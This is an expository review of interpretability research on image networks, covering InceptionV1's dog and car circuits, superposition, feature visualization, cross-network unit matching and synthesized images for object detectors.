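The number of dog-head representations in InceptionV1 depends on the layer. In the middle layers, no single unit responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads. Later layers have more than one unit that responds to both. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe short-snouted and long-snouted versions of dog-head units. They also confirm that the weights flip between the left-facing and right-facing inputs to the unit that joins them, and they found mirrored pairs for other things, such as snouts and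 people standing beside animals. They warn that a pair may not mirror exactly, because one unit can have slightly different connections or a small exception.

If this account of the circuit is right, damaging one pathway should affect recognition only of animals that face that way. In his talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports a test in which the network misclassified animals facing right when the right-facing head-and-neck unit was removed. The slides give no error rates, so it is hard to say how much the recognition depends on that unit.

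Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found a similar pattern while studying directions instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In mixed4b, one direction responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both feed a direction for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds one direction for fluffy white dog fur and two for dog legs in mixed4d. Bozoukov traced these links by removing the activations most closely related to a direction and finding which activations in the next layer changed most. The study is small and has only one worked example, again from InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, so it can't show that the pattern occurs in other networks.

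Better evidence on how networks respond to mirrored views comes from neuroscience. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, rendered 3D objects from nine angles between −90° and +90° and tested whether a layer responds alike to mirrored views but differently to other pairs of views. Their index is a correlation, so its maximum is 1. In AlexNet, the index for faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals stayed below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in fc6, the first fully connected layer. For cars it was high from the first layer on, probably because the front and back of a car also roughly mirror each other. VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, also reached their highest values in fully connected layers or in layers that average over positions. ViT,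 which isn't convolutional, did not show the effect.

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. First, with increasing depth, flipping a photo comes closer to just flipping the layer's activation maps. That requires the same unit to respond to a feature and its mirror image. Separate left-facing and right-facing dog units would not meet this requirement, since flipping the photo would move the activity from one unit to the other. Second, the next layer combines activations from all positions, so the side the feature was on no longer matters.

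Farzmahdi and colleagues also showed that whether a network merges mirrored versions of an object depends on its training labels. They trained networks of the same architecture on photographs of house numbers, half of them flipped. A network trained to label a mirrored 7 as a 7 also responded alike to mirrored views of faces, which it had never seen. A network trained on the same images, but with the mirrored digits labeled as ten separate categories, did not. ImageNet gives a dog the same label whichever way it faces, so this result suggests that the two pathways in InceptionV1 should join. The study doesn't show whether other networks join them with the same circuit, because it measured whole layers and did not trace connections between units.

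### Wheels below, windows above

The car circuit combines parts instead of views. A unit in mixed4c responds to cars, and its three largest inputs from mixed4b are units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Olah and colleagues found that the weights depend on position. Wheels raise the car unit's activation at the bottom of its input area, and car windows raise it at the top. This helps the unit distinguish a car from the same parts in a different arrangement. For example, if the grid of weights had only two rows, with a weight of 1 for windows in the top row, 1 for wheels in the bottom row and 0 elsewhere, an upright car would score 2 and an upside-down car would score 0.

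In the next layer, mixed4d, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several units rather than concentrated in one. These units seem mainly to respond to other things, particularly dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain it as a way to save units for more important tasks, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, later checked the car circuit with an automated method. For a unit $m$ in one layer and a unit $n$ in the next, they computed the score

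$$|a_m| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m},$$

where $a_m$ and $a_n$ are the activations, and averaged it over 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. The score is high if $m$ is strongly active on cars and a small increase in its activation would noticeably raise that of $n$. The method then picks a fixed number of units per layer, here five, and keeps revising the choice until the chosen units are the ones most strongly connected to each other.

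It recovered all four units of the original circuit (4b:491, 4b:237, 4b:373 and the car unit, 4c:447). It also found further units in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d that Rajaram and colleagues describe as selective for cars. This complicates the original account, because 4c:447 isn't the only car unit in mixed4c, and the car feature in mixed4d doesn't seem to depend entirely on dog units. However, Rajaram and colleagues illustrate these units with the photographs that activate them most, and in those a unit that responds a little less to dogs than to cars would look like a pure car unit. The researchers also chose to have five units per layer, so that number isn't a finding.

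They then replaced the activations along the circuit with ones from a photograph of a banana and measured how much the network's output changed on sports cars. The output changed more than it did for circuits selected by the size of their weights. In a second experiment, they retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined objects from two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. Cutting connections between units with the largest weights barely affected accuracy, much like cutting connections between random units. Large weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what a network relies on. This is a concern for circuits read from weights, although Olah and colleagues also checked what each unit responds to, which the automated comparison did not.

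The second experiment also comes closer than the earlier removal studies to testing whether a group of units represents a category. When Rajaram and colleagues cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car next to a loafer, the network became about equally likely to choose any label that included a loafer, so its choice still depended on the loafer but no longer on the sports car. The circuits for "tabby and pyjamas" and "tabby and joystick" shared five units across three layers, so the network seems to reuse part of its tabby representation. However, training on these combined labels rewards a network for detecting each object separately, and ordinary ImageNet training may produce less clearly separated groups.

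### Why one unit can belong to cats and cars

Unit 4e:55 is the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* had already described it in 2017 as a unit for cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that single units may not be the right way to divide up a network. Images synthesized for the unit show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Olah and colleagues therefore argue that the unit isn't responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots.

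InceptionV1 has a unit for cars in layer mixed4c, and units in later layers mix cars with cats or dogs. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" takes this as evidence that the mixing isn't just a failure to separate cars from these animals.

A made-up layer of three units shows how a network can mix features and still recover them. Unit A responds to terriers, unit B to hounds and unit C to poodles, and all three also respond to cars:

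| Photograph | A | B | C | Car score: max(0, A + B + C − 2) | Terrier score: max(0, A − B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrier and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Three units represent four features, and the next layer can detect cars and terriers correctly as long as they appear separately. In the last row, where both appear, it misses the terrier, so this sharing works well only if dogs and cars rarely occur together. A layer with hundreds of units has far more room for such sharing, because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of units $n$, while only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles.

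*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tests the same idea in small networks. One had 40 hidden units and learned to output the absolute values of 100 inputs, each 0.8 times as important as the one before. Computing an absolute value takes two units, so without sharing, 40 units could handle only 20 inputs. As the inputs became sparser (each was zero more of the time), a few units began to help compute several of the less important inputs' absolute values, and eventually every unit was shared. At intermediate levels of sparsity, some networks had many units that each handled a single input and a few that each handled many. InceptionV1 similarly has both apparently pure units and units like 4e:55. But the resemblance is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the features for the small networks, while nobody has a list of the features in photographs.

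Polysemantic units are a problem for any count of units per category, such as the 15 for buildings or the 25 for buses. Network Dissection labels each unit with only its best-matching concept, so 4e:55 could count as a cat unit or a car unit but not both. A category that shares its units with dogs might get no units, even if the network recognizes it well. Removing units doesn't fully solve this, because removing 4e:55 could damage the recognition of both cats and cars. The counts also depend on the layer. According to the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, units in mixed5b no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas, even though it is the mixed layer closest to the output.

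Superposition is much less of a problem for the claim that a category has one direction. In the table, A + B + C is such a direction for cars. It equals 3 for a car and 1 for a dog of any of the three breeds, whereas each unit alone responds equally to cars and to its own breed. Inspecting units one at a time also seems to miss some features altogether. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes directions, found with sparse autoencoders, that respond to curves at orientations for which no single unit was known.

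### Several appearances behind one unit

A network's output layer certainly has one unit per category, because training requires it. Each unit has to respond to everything the category's name covers. A grocery store, for instance, may appear as rows of produce or as a building behind a car park. Feature visualization normally produces only one picture per unit, and earlier researchers had found that starting from different random noise usually led to the same picture. Sometimes the picture also mixed fragments of different appearances.

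Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, started the usual optimization from blurry averages of training photographs instead of from noise. For each category, they ran the roughly 1,300 training photographs through a version of AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 activations of layer fc7. They compressed these to 50 numbers per photograph, placed the photographs on a plane so that those with similar activations lay close together, and divided the plane into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster to make one starting image per cluster.

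For the bell pepper unit, this produced a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. For the grocery store unit, it produced rows of different fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from outside. The network's top labels for two of the fruit and vegetable pictures were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second, although the researchers had optimized both pictures for the grocery store unit.

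Part of this variety comes from the method. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten by hand, and the averaged photographs already contain the colours and rough layout of a certain type of picture. But the optimization can also change what the starting image shows. When they started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the result looked like a whole pepper, which may mean that the unit gives little weight to the stuffing. For one hidden unit, starting from a white photocopier and starting from a truck both produced a yellow dog. The pictures therefore provide some evidence about the units, but the number of pictures shouldn't be taken as the number of appearances a unit distinguishes. *Feature Visualization* reports only limited success with the method.

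Nguyen and colleagues also studied hidden units, using the 1,000 test photographs, out of 50,000, that most activated each unit. In the first two layers they saw no clear variety. From the third layer on, the pictures for a unit differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. A picture produced for one unit in fc6 looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the unit's top photographs also included whales and sharks. The unit might respond to "something underwater" or to several unrelated things that happen to be found underwater, and two further methods didn't settle which.

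That example shows how little a polysemantic unit differs from one that covers several appearances of the same thing. The dog-head unit and 4e:55 each respond to two quite different arrangements of pixels. We call the first a dog-head unit because people regard left-facing and right-facing dog heads as the same kind of thing, a difference between the two units that can't be identified from their activations alone.

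### The universality claim of 2020

Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they call universality. If this holds for dog heads, a retrained InceptionV1 or a ResNet should also develop separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads and then join them.

Olah and colleagues' evidence that features recur across networks concerns features much simpler than dog heads or cars. They show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse or blurry one, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. They also mention InceptionV3, networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet, and plain convolutional networks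 that they trained from scratch. They show no dog-head, car or other category unit outside InceptionV1, and no circuit that recurs across networks.

Extending the result from curves to dogs would be risky. Curve detectors are useful in any network that processes photographs, but dog detectors are much less useful in one trained on scenes such as bedrooms and airfields. Retraining AlexNet from ImageNet to scenes turned dog units into horse and cow units, which suggests that category units depend on the task in a way that curve detectors may not. Olah and colleagues had also studied the later layers less thoroughly. Olah estimates that they understood about 3,000 of 10,000 units well, with about 80 percent coverage in the early layers, so coverage of the later ones must have been far lower.

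Another experiment in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* extends the evidence for universality slightly beyond curve detectors. The researchers trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, whose design forced half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly, but it developed counterparts of several families of InceptionV1 units, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction in which fur parts. Fur is more closely related to dogs than curves are, but many other animals have it too.

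Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this establishes little. They presented universality as one of three deliberately speculative claims, called their evidence for it "anecdotal", and said that the recurrence of some low-level features might be the exception. They thought convincing evidence would require researchers to characterize several features carefully and show that those same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, researchers would also have to find matching features over several layers of each model, connected by the same pattern of weights.

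## Four copies of AlexNet trained from different random starts

The 2020 universality claim rested on features that researchers had picked by hand. In 2015, Li and colleagues had compared whole layers without choosing features in advance, though in a much narrower setting. Their four networks, Net1 to Net4, differ only in their random starting weights and are about equally accurate, so any differences between their units reflect different but equally good solutions.

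Li and colleagues ran the networks on ImageNet's validation photographs and computed the correlation between every unit in Net1 and every unit in the same layer of Net2. For conv1, which has 96 units, this gives a 96 × 96 table. They used two different rules to pair the units based on these correlations.

### Two ways to pair units

Under free matching (their term is semi-matching), each unit in Net1 takes the unit in Net2 with which it correlates most, even if another unit has already taken it. Under unique matching, each unit in Net2 can have only one partner, and an algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total correlation. A made-up layer with three units per network shows the difference:

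| | Net2: X | Net2: Y | Net2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net1: A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Net1: B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Net1: C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Free matching pairs both A and B with X, and C with Z, for a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. Unique matching can pair only one of A and B with X. The best total is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.1, with B paired with Y. B's correlation therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.3, even though X behaves much like B. Some later work, such as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. That rule would keep A–X and C–Z and drop B.

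Li and colleagues found that the two rules agreed for most conv1 units, but where the rules disagreed, the unique partner was often a much worse match. They imagine one network with six face units and another with five, which would explain the poor matches because unique matching would pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. They don't identify such a group of face units in either network.

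Not all units had a good partner even under free matching. In conv1, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. The share of Net1's units without a match above 0.5 was much higher in later layers:

| Layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

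About 80 of the 96 units in conv1 had a match, but only about 30 of the 384 in conv4. The threshold is low, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Li and colleagues describe conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the highest average correlations, but by this count conv5 matches less well than every layer except conv4.

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so a second comparison used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Correlation also ignores how active the units are, which differed a lot between networks. The most active conv2 unit for horizontal lines in Net1 had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 averaged about 27.

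### Predicting one unit from several

A unit without a single good partner might still correspond to a combination of units. To test this, Li and colleagues tried to reproduce each unit in one network as a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. If $x_i$ are the activations in the first network and $y_j$ those in the second, they looked for weights $w_{ji}$ that minimize

$$\sum \Big(y_j - \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ji}|,$$

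where the first sum runs over units, images and positions. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero as $\lambda$ grows. If every unit had an exact counterpart, one non-zero weight per unit would be enough. If one layer were an arbitrary rotation of the other, each unit would need a large number of them.

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty that set most weights to zero hardly increased the error. With the settings Li and colleagues chose, it took an average of 4.7 units to predict a unit in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They conclude that these layers contain both units that recur individually and small groups that recur only as a whole. In a separate analysis, they clustered the conv2 units and found such groups. For example, four units in Net1 and three in Net2 respond to green objects, and three units in each network respond to red and magenta objects.

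The smaller number for conv2 doesn't mean that its units correspond more closely, because the predictions were also worse. The average errors were:

| Layer | No penalty | Best penalty tried | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

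The strongest penalty should leave hardly any weights, so a mapping that predicts almost nothing probably has an error of about 0.5. The best mapping removes about two thirds of that error in conv1, a third in conv2, 13 percent in conv4 and 9 percent in conv5.

Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the predictions fail from conv3 on. The representations may really differ, or the fitting may have gone wrong. There is some reason to suspect the fitting, because the table shows higher error in all five layers without a penalty than with a small one. Removing the penalty can't make the best attainable fit worse, since it doesn't rule out any weights. The fits without a penalty either stopped short of the best weights or adapted too closely to the images used for fitting.

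The paper concludes that different runs share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that span them. The prediction test supports this conclusion fairly well for conv1 and partly for conv2, where the units respond to edges, colours and simple patterns, but not for conv3, conv4 or conv5. The lamp, dog and building units described earlier come from the output of conv5, so the test doesn't show whether two runs share a subspace for object categories.

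### A missing partner is not a missing category

Both networks recognize the same thousand categories about equally well. Because AlexNet's layers form a single chain, everything the output layer uses to recognize a dog has to pass through conv4 in both networks. The 92 percent for conv4 is therefore not the share of Net1's information that is missing from Net2.

Two networks can divide the same category in different ways. Suppose Net1 has one unit for left-facing dogs and one for right-facing dogs, while Net2 has one for terriers and one for poodles:

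| Photograph | Net1: left-facing | Net1: right-facing | Net2: terrier | Net2: poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrier facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle facing left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there are $N$ photographs, and these four are the only ones with dogs, the correlation between any unit in Net1 and any unit in Net2 is

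$$r = \frac{N-4}{2N-4}.$$

For eight photographs this is 1/3, and it stays below 0.5 no matter how many photographs are added, so all four units would count as unmatched. But in both Net1 and Net2, the two units sum to 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else, so the networks have exactly the same direction for dogs.

The prediction test would miss this agreement too. The terrier and poodle units don't depend on which way the dog faces, so no weighted sum of them reproduces the left-facing unit. The two pairs of units span different planes that share only the dog direction. Finding the agreement would require fitting a direction for dogs in each network and comparing the two, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

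A unit can also lack a partner because it mixes unrelated features, as 4e:55 mixes cats and cars. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much this lowers the correlation. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its best partner mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With three features, this is about 0.58. With four, it is 0.5, so the pair would fail Li and colleagues' threshold even though both networks represent the feature.

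### Comparing subspaces directly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested the shared-subspace claim with a stricter method. By their definition, a group of units in one network matches a group in another if weighted sums of the units in each group can approximate every unit in the other. The error for each unit can be at most $\varepsilon$ times as long as $z$, the vector of that unit's activations on all the inputs. Their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly discards any that the remaining units of the other network can't approximate this closely. The similarity of the two layers is the share of units that remain at the end.

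Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each experiment, using VGG and ResNet architectures on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The similarity between networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output. Two accurate networks must produce similar labels, so the researchers don't take the agreement near the output as a sign that the networks learned the same features. Even in the layers that agreed overall, almost no single unit or small group of units had a match in another network.

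Much of this apparent contradiction with Li and colleagues' result for conv1 could come from the criterion. If two units have a correlation of 0.5, the best multiple of one leaves about 87 percent of the other's length unexplained (ignoring differences in their averages), so the pair fails at any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.87. In the dog example, 71 percent of the left-facing unit's length is unexplained, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the algorithm would discard all four units and report a similarity of zero. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor way to compare them.

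### Are the units arbitrary?

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They rotated one network's activations in a random direction, in steps, and recomputed the average correlation between paired units. In both early and late convolutional layers, the correlation was highest without any rotation and fell gradually as the rotation increased. If the networks shared a subspace but the units spanning it were arbitrary, the rotation shouldn't have made the units match any worse.

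So the units of different runs correspond to some extent, in late layers as well as early ones. This qualifies Li and colleagues' conclusion that runs share subspaces but not units, although a correspondence can be well above chance and still be loose. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a similar but weaker tendency in independently trained language models.

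Khosla and Williams also object to free matching as a measure of similarity. Suppose two small networks have three units each, no unit in one resembles any unit in the other, and a third network contains copies of all six. Free matching rates each small network as perfectly similar to the large one, which could wrongly suggest that the small networks are similar to each other. Khosla and Williams propose soft matching instead. It gives each unit in a network equal weight, lets a unit split its weight among several partners, and requires all the weight in both networks to be matched. In this example, it gives each small network a similarity of 0.5 to the large one. For layers of equal size, soft matching reduces to unique matching.

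Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) are more sceptical in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They widened ResNet20 by up to 32 times to see whether runs of very wide networks converge on the same units. The correlation between uniquely paired units, averaged over all layers, stayed nearly constant as width increased. It was also lower between two trained networks than between two with random weights, for all but the narrowest networks.

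That second result makes raw correlations hard to interpret. Li and colleagues compared only trained networks, so we can't tell how many of their conv1 matches would have appeared without training. The result doesn't contradict the rotation experiment, which compares a network's units with mixtures of those same units, not with the units of an untrained network. Units can match units in another run better than random mixtures do, even if training makes the runs diverge.

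Brown and colleagues also studied averaging the weights of two networks. Earlier work, including Git Re-Basin, had found that averaging two trained networks does little damage if they are wide enough and the units of one are first reordered to fit the other. Brown and colleagues found that widening the networks also helps when the units aren't reordered, and even when one of the networks has random weights. Wide networks seem to tolerate disturbances better, which would make averaging work even if they don't learn more similar units.

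Brown and colleagues next tested whether any other set of directions would serve a network equally well. They rotated a layer of a small network that had reached 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze the rotated layer and retrained the layers above it. The accuracy dropped significantly and didn't recover. In the earlier experiment by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points after retraining above a rotated layer. The results probably differ because Brown and colleagues rotated the totals before the function that sets negative values to zero, which changed the information that function removed. A rotation after that function loses no information, and the next layer can undo it.

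Finally, they trained new networks that kept the first few layers of an existing one and learned the rest from a new random start. Copying two early blocks of layers noticeably raised the correlation between units, both in ConvNeXt and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. This suggests that some of the disagreement in later layers begins with arbitrary differences in the early ones. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that in pairs of VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best pairing of units approached its final form earlier in training for the lower layers than for the higher ones.

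Shared subspaces and mismatched units may be incompatible under some conditions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) presents a proof that if two networks are small enough relative to a hard enough task, and they agree up to a linear transformation in adjacent layers, then their individual units must agree too. The proof defines "small" and "hard" precisely, and it is unclear whether AlexNet or a widened ResNet comes close to meeting those definitions.

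### Separating mixed features before matching

Longon and colleagues tested whether mixed features hide agreement between runs. They began with small networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Pairs trained from different random starts combined their shared features in different ways, and for almost every unit the best match between feature mixtures was below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the resulting directions instead of the units. The average correlation rose sharply with 16 or 32 units, coming close to 1 with 32. It fell with 8 units, possibly because the two networks shared few features.

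Longon and colleagues repeated this with pairs of ResNet50 and pairs of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. In the deep layer they tested in each architecture, the learned directions matched better than the units. In the intermediate layer, matching improved for the transformer but got worse for ResNet50. They suggest that ResNet50's intermediate features are simple and already fairly well separated, so the autoencoder adds more error than it removes.

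This fits the pattern in AlexNet, where the units that match worst are in the later layers, but it is indirect evidence. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may build new representations instead of separating existing ones. Their results were also mixed when they used weighted sums to predict one run from the other. Compared with predicting units from units, scores were generally higher when learned directions predicted the other network's units, but lower when they predicted its learned directions.

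Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, criticize this literature for typically comparing a handful of models on one data set, with one measure, and only after training has finished. A more important gap for object categories is that the retraining experiments report averages over layers rather than results for particular categories, so they don't show whether a unit for buses recurs more or less reliably than a unit for striped textures.

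*Complete or Sparse* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from VGG-19, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2. The researchers automatically scored how selective each unit's responses are and found the unit's highest correlation with any unit in another network. They compared each network with each of the other three, and in all twelve comparisons more selective units tended to have closer counterparts. A layer with a low average could therefore still contain a minority of selective units that recur fairly well. However, these networks differ in architecture, and a highly selective unit may respond to a texture rather than an object category.

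## Images synthesized from four object detection networks

Researchers can also compare networks without pairing units. They change an image until one network detects a bus in it, then check whether a second network does too. Cao and Johnson did this with four detection networks in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021). They also synthesized the same category at different sizes from a single network, which gives some idea whether that network responds to one form of a dog or several.

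### How the four networks differ

A detection network outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. The four networks learned to do this from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people labelled objects from 80 categories. All four begin with the same kind of backbone, which turns pixels into activation maps and consists of a ResNet-50 and a feature pyramid network (FPN). The FPN produces maps at several resolutions so that later layers can use the fine maps for small objects and the coarse maps for large ones.

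RetinaNet works in a single stage. It covers the image with anchors, which are preset boxes of various sizes and shapes. For each anchor, it outputs a score for every category and a correction that moves and resizes the anchor to fit the object. FCOS also works in a single stage, but it predicts categories and a box from each point of the activation maps, without anchors.

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network picks out regions that may contain an object of any kind, and a second network then assigns each region a category and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN works the same way but also outputs a mask that marks which pixels in the box belong to the object.

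### Synthesizing an image for a list of boxes

Feature visualization works on a classifier's output because the score for each category varies continuously with the pixels. A detection network's final list of boxes does not vary continuously, because the network produces many more candidate boxes than there are objects, and a final step deletes those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box. It removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box of the same category that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box.

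A deleted candidate has no effect on the final list. If the list has no bus, a tiny change to any one pixel will almost always leave it without a bus, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which pixels to change.

Cao and Johnson get round this by giving the raw candidates temporary targets. Let $\Phi(I)$ be the candidates that the network produces for image $I$, $f$ the deletion step, and $L$ the list of boxes they want. They look for an image $I$ and a set of targets $Z$ that solve

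$$\min_{I,\,Z}\ \lambda\, d(Z, \Phi(I)) + R(I) \quad \text{subject to } f(Z) = L,$$

where $d$ measures how far the candidates are from their targets in category and box position, $R$ penalizes unnatural-looking images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

They alternate between two updates. With the image fixed, they choose targets that differ as little as possible from the current candidates but would give exactly the list $L$ after the deletion step. With the targets fixed, they change the pixels slightly to bring the candidates closer to those targets. Only the pixel update needs a gradient, and that gradient doesn't pass through the deletion step.

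In the following made-up example, the list $L$ contains a single bus, and the deletion step removes candidates with a confidence below 0.2:

| Candidate | Current output | Deletion step | Temporary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, overlaps the wanted box most | Bus, 0.4 | Keeps it | Bus, in exactly the wanted position |
| B, almost the same box as A | Bus, 0.3 | Deletes it as a duplicate | No change |
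| C, elsewhere in the image | Dog, 0.7 | Keeps it | Background |
| D, elsewhere in the image | Chair, 0.1 | Deletes it as too weak | No change |

The next pixel update raises A's bus score, moves A's box and lowers C's dog score. It leaves out B and D, which wouldn't reach the final list. Cao and Johnson repeat this cycle 1,000 times per image, taking one gradient step each time, and periodically blur the image to suppress noise. For the two-stage networks, they set separate targets for the region proposals and the second network's predictions.

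The lists of boxes came from COCO's validation photographs. The synthesized people have faces, shirts and shoes, and the cars have wheels, windows and lights. An object's form also depends on its surroundings. People on horses, on motorcycles, under umbrellas and next to tables look different from one another, even though the list contains only the label "person" and a box for each person. Some of this difference could come from the shape of the box, since a rider's box has different proportions from a pedestrian's.

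Images from Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN show clear outlines and internal parts, such as a horse's ear, eye and hoof. RetinaNet and FCOS also produce clear small objects, but their large objects often look like a jumble of parts. Cao and Johnson suspect that single-stage networks, and RetinaNet in particular, have trouble with the overall structure of a large object. The two-stage networks resample the features of each region before classifying it, which may help with this.

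### Showing one network's images to another

Cao and Johnson compared the networks numerically using average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if its category is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, and each true box can be matched only once. To compute AP, one ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and, at each correct box, calculates precision, the share of boxes up to that point in the ranking that are correct. AP is roughly the average of these values, with zero for every object the network missed.

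Suppose an image contains two buses and the network draws three boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 at the first bus and 2/3 at the second, so AP, their average, is about 0.83. COCO's version averages over categories and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. AP also depends on software details, and *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) warns that two scores are comparable only if they come from the same images and settings.

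Cao and Johnson synthesized images for 1,000 COCO layouts with each network and then ran all four networks on all the images. These are the AP scores for boxes:

| Images made from | Tested on RetinaNet | Tested on FCOS | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 91.6 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| FCOS | 56.2 | 95.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.6 | 75.1 | 94.8 | 86.1 |
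| Mask R-CNN, boxes only | 69.4 | 69.3 | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes and masks | 63.1 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 93.6 |

Every network scores above 90 on the images synthesized from it. Cao and Johnson attribute the shortfall from 100 to small objects, crowded scenes, poor annotations and the strictest threshold, which requires a nearly pixel-perfect box for a small object.

These scores are much higher than those for photographs. The lowest RetinaNet score in the table is 56.2, on images made from FCOS. Detectron2, the software library that supplied the trained networks, lists an AP of 37.4 or 38.7 on COCO photographs for a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, depending on how long it trained. Synthesized objects are presumably easier to find because they are made only to trigger a detection, whereas objects in photographs can be blurred or half hidden. The scores on other networks also show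 that the patterns in the images mostly aren't ones that trigger only the network they came from.

Cao and Johnson interpret a network's high score on images synthesized from another network as a sign that the two use similar visual cues. But the scores can't be a pure measure of similarity, because they depend on which of the two networks the images come from. RetinaNet scores 74.6 on Faster R-CNN's images, while Faster R-CNN scores 59.4 on RetinaNet's.

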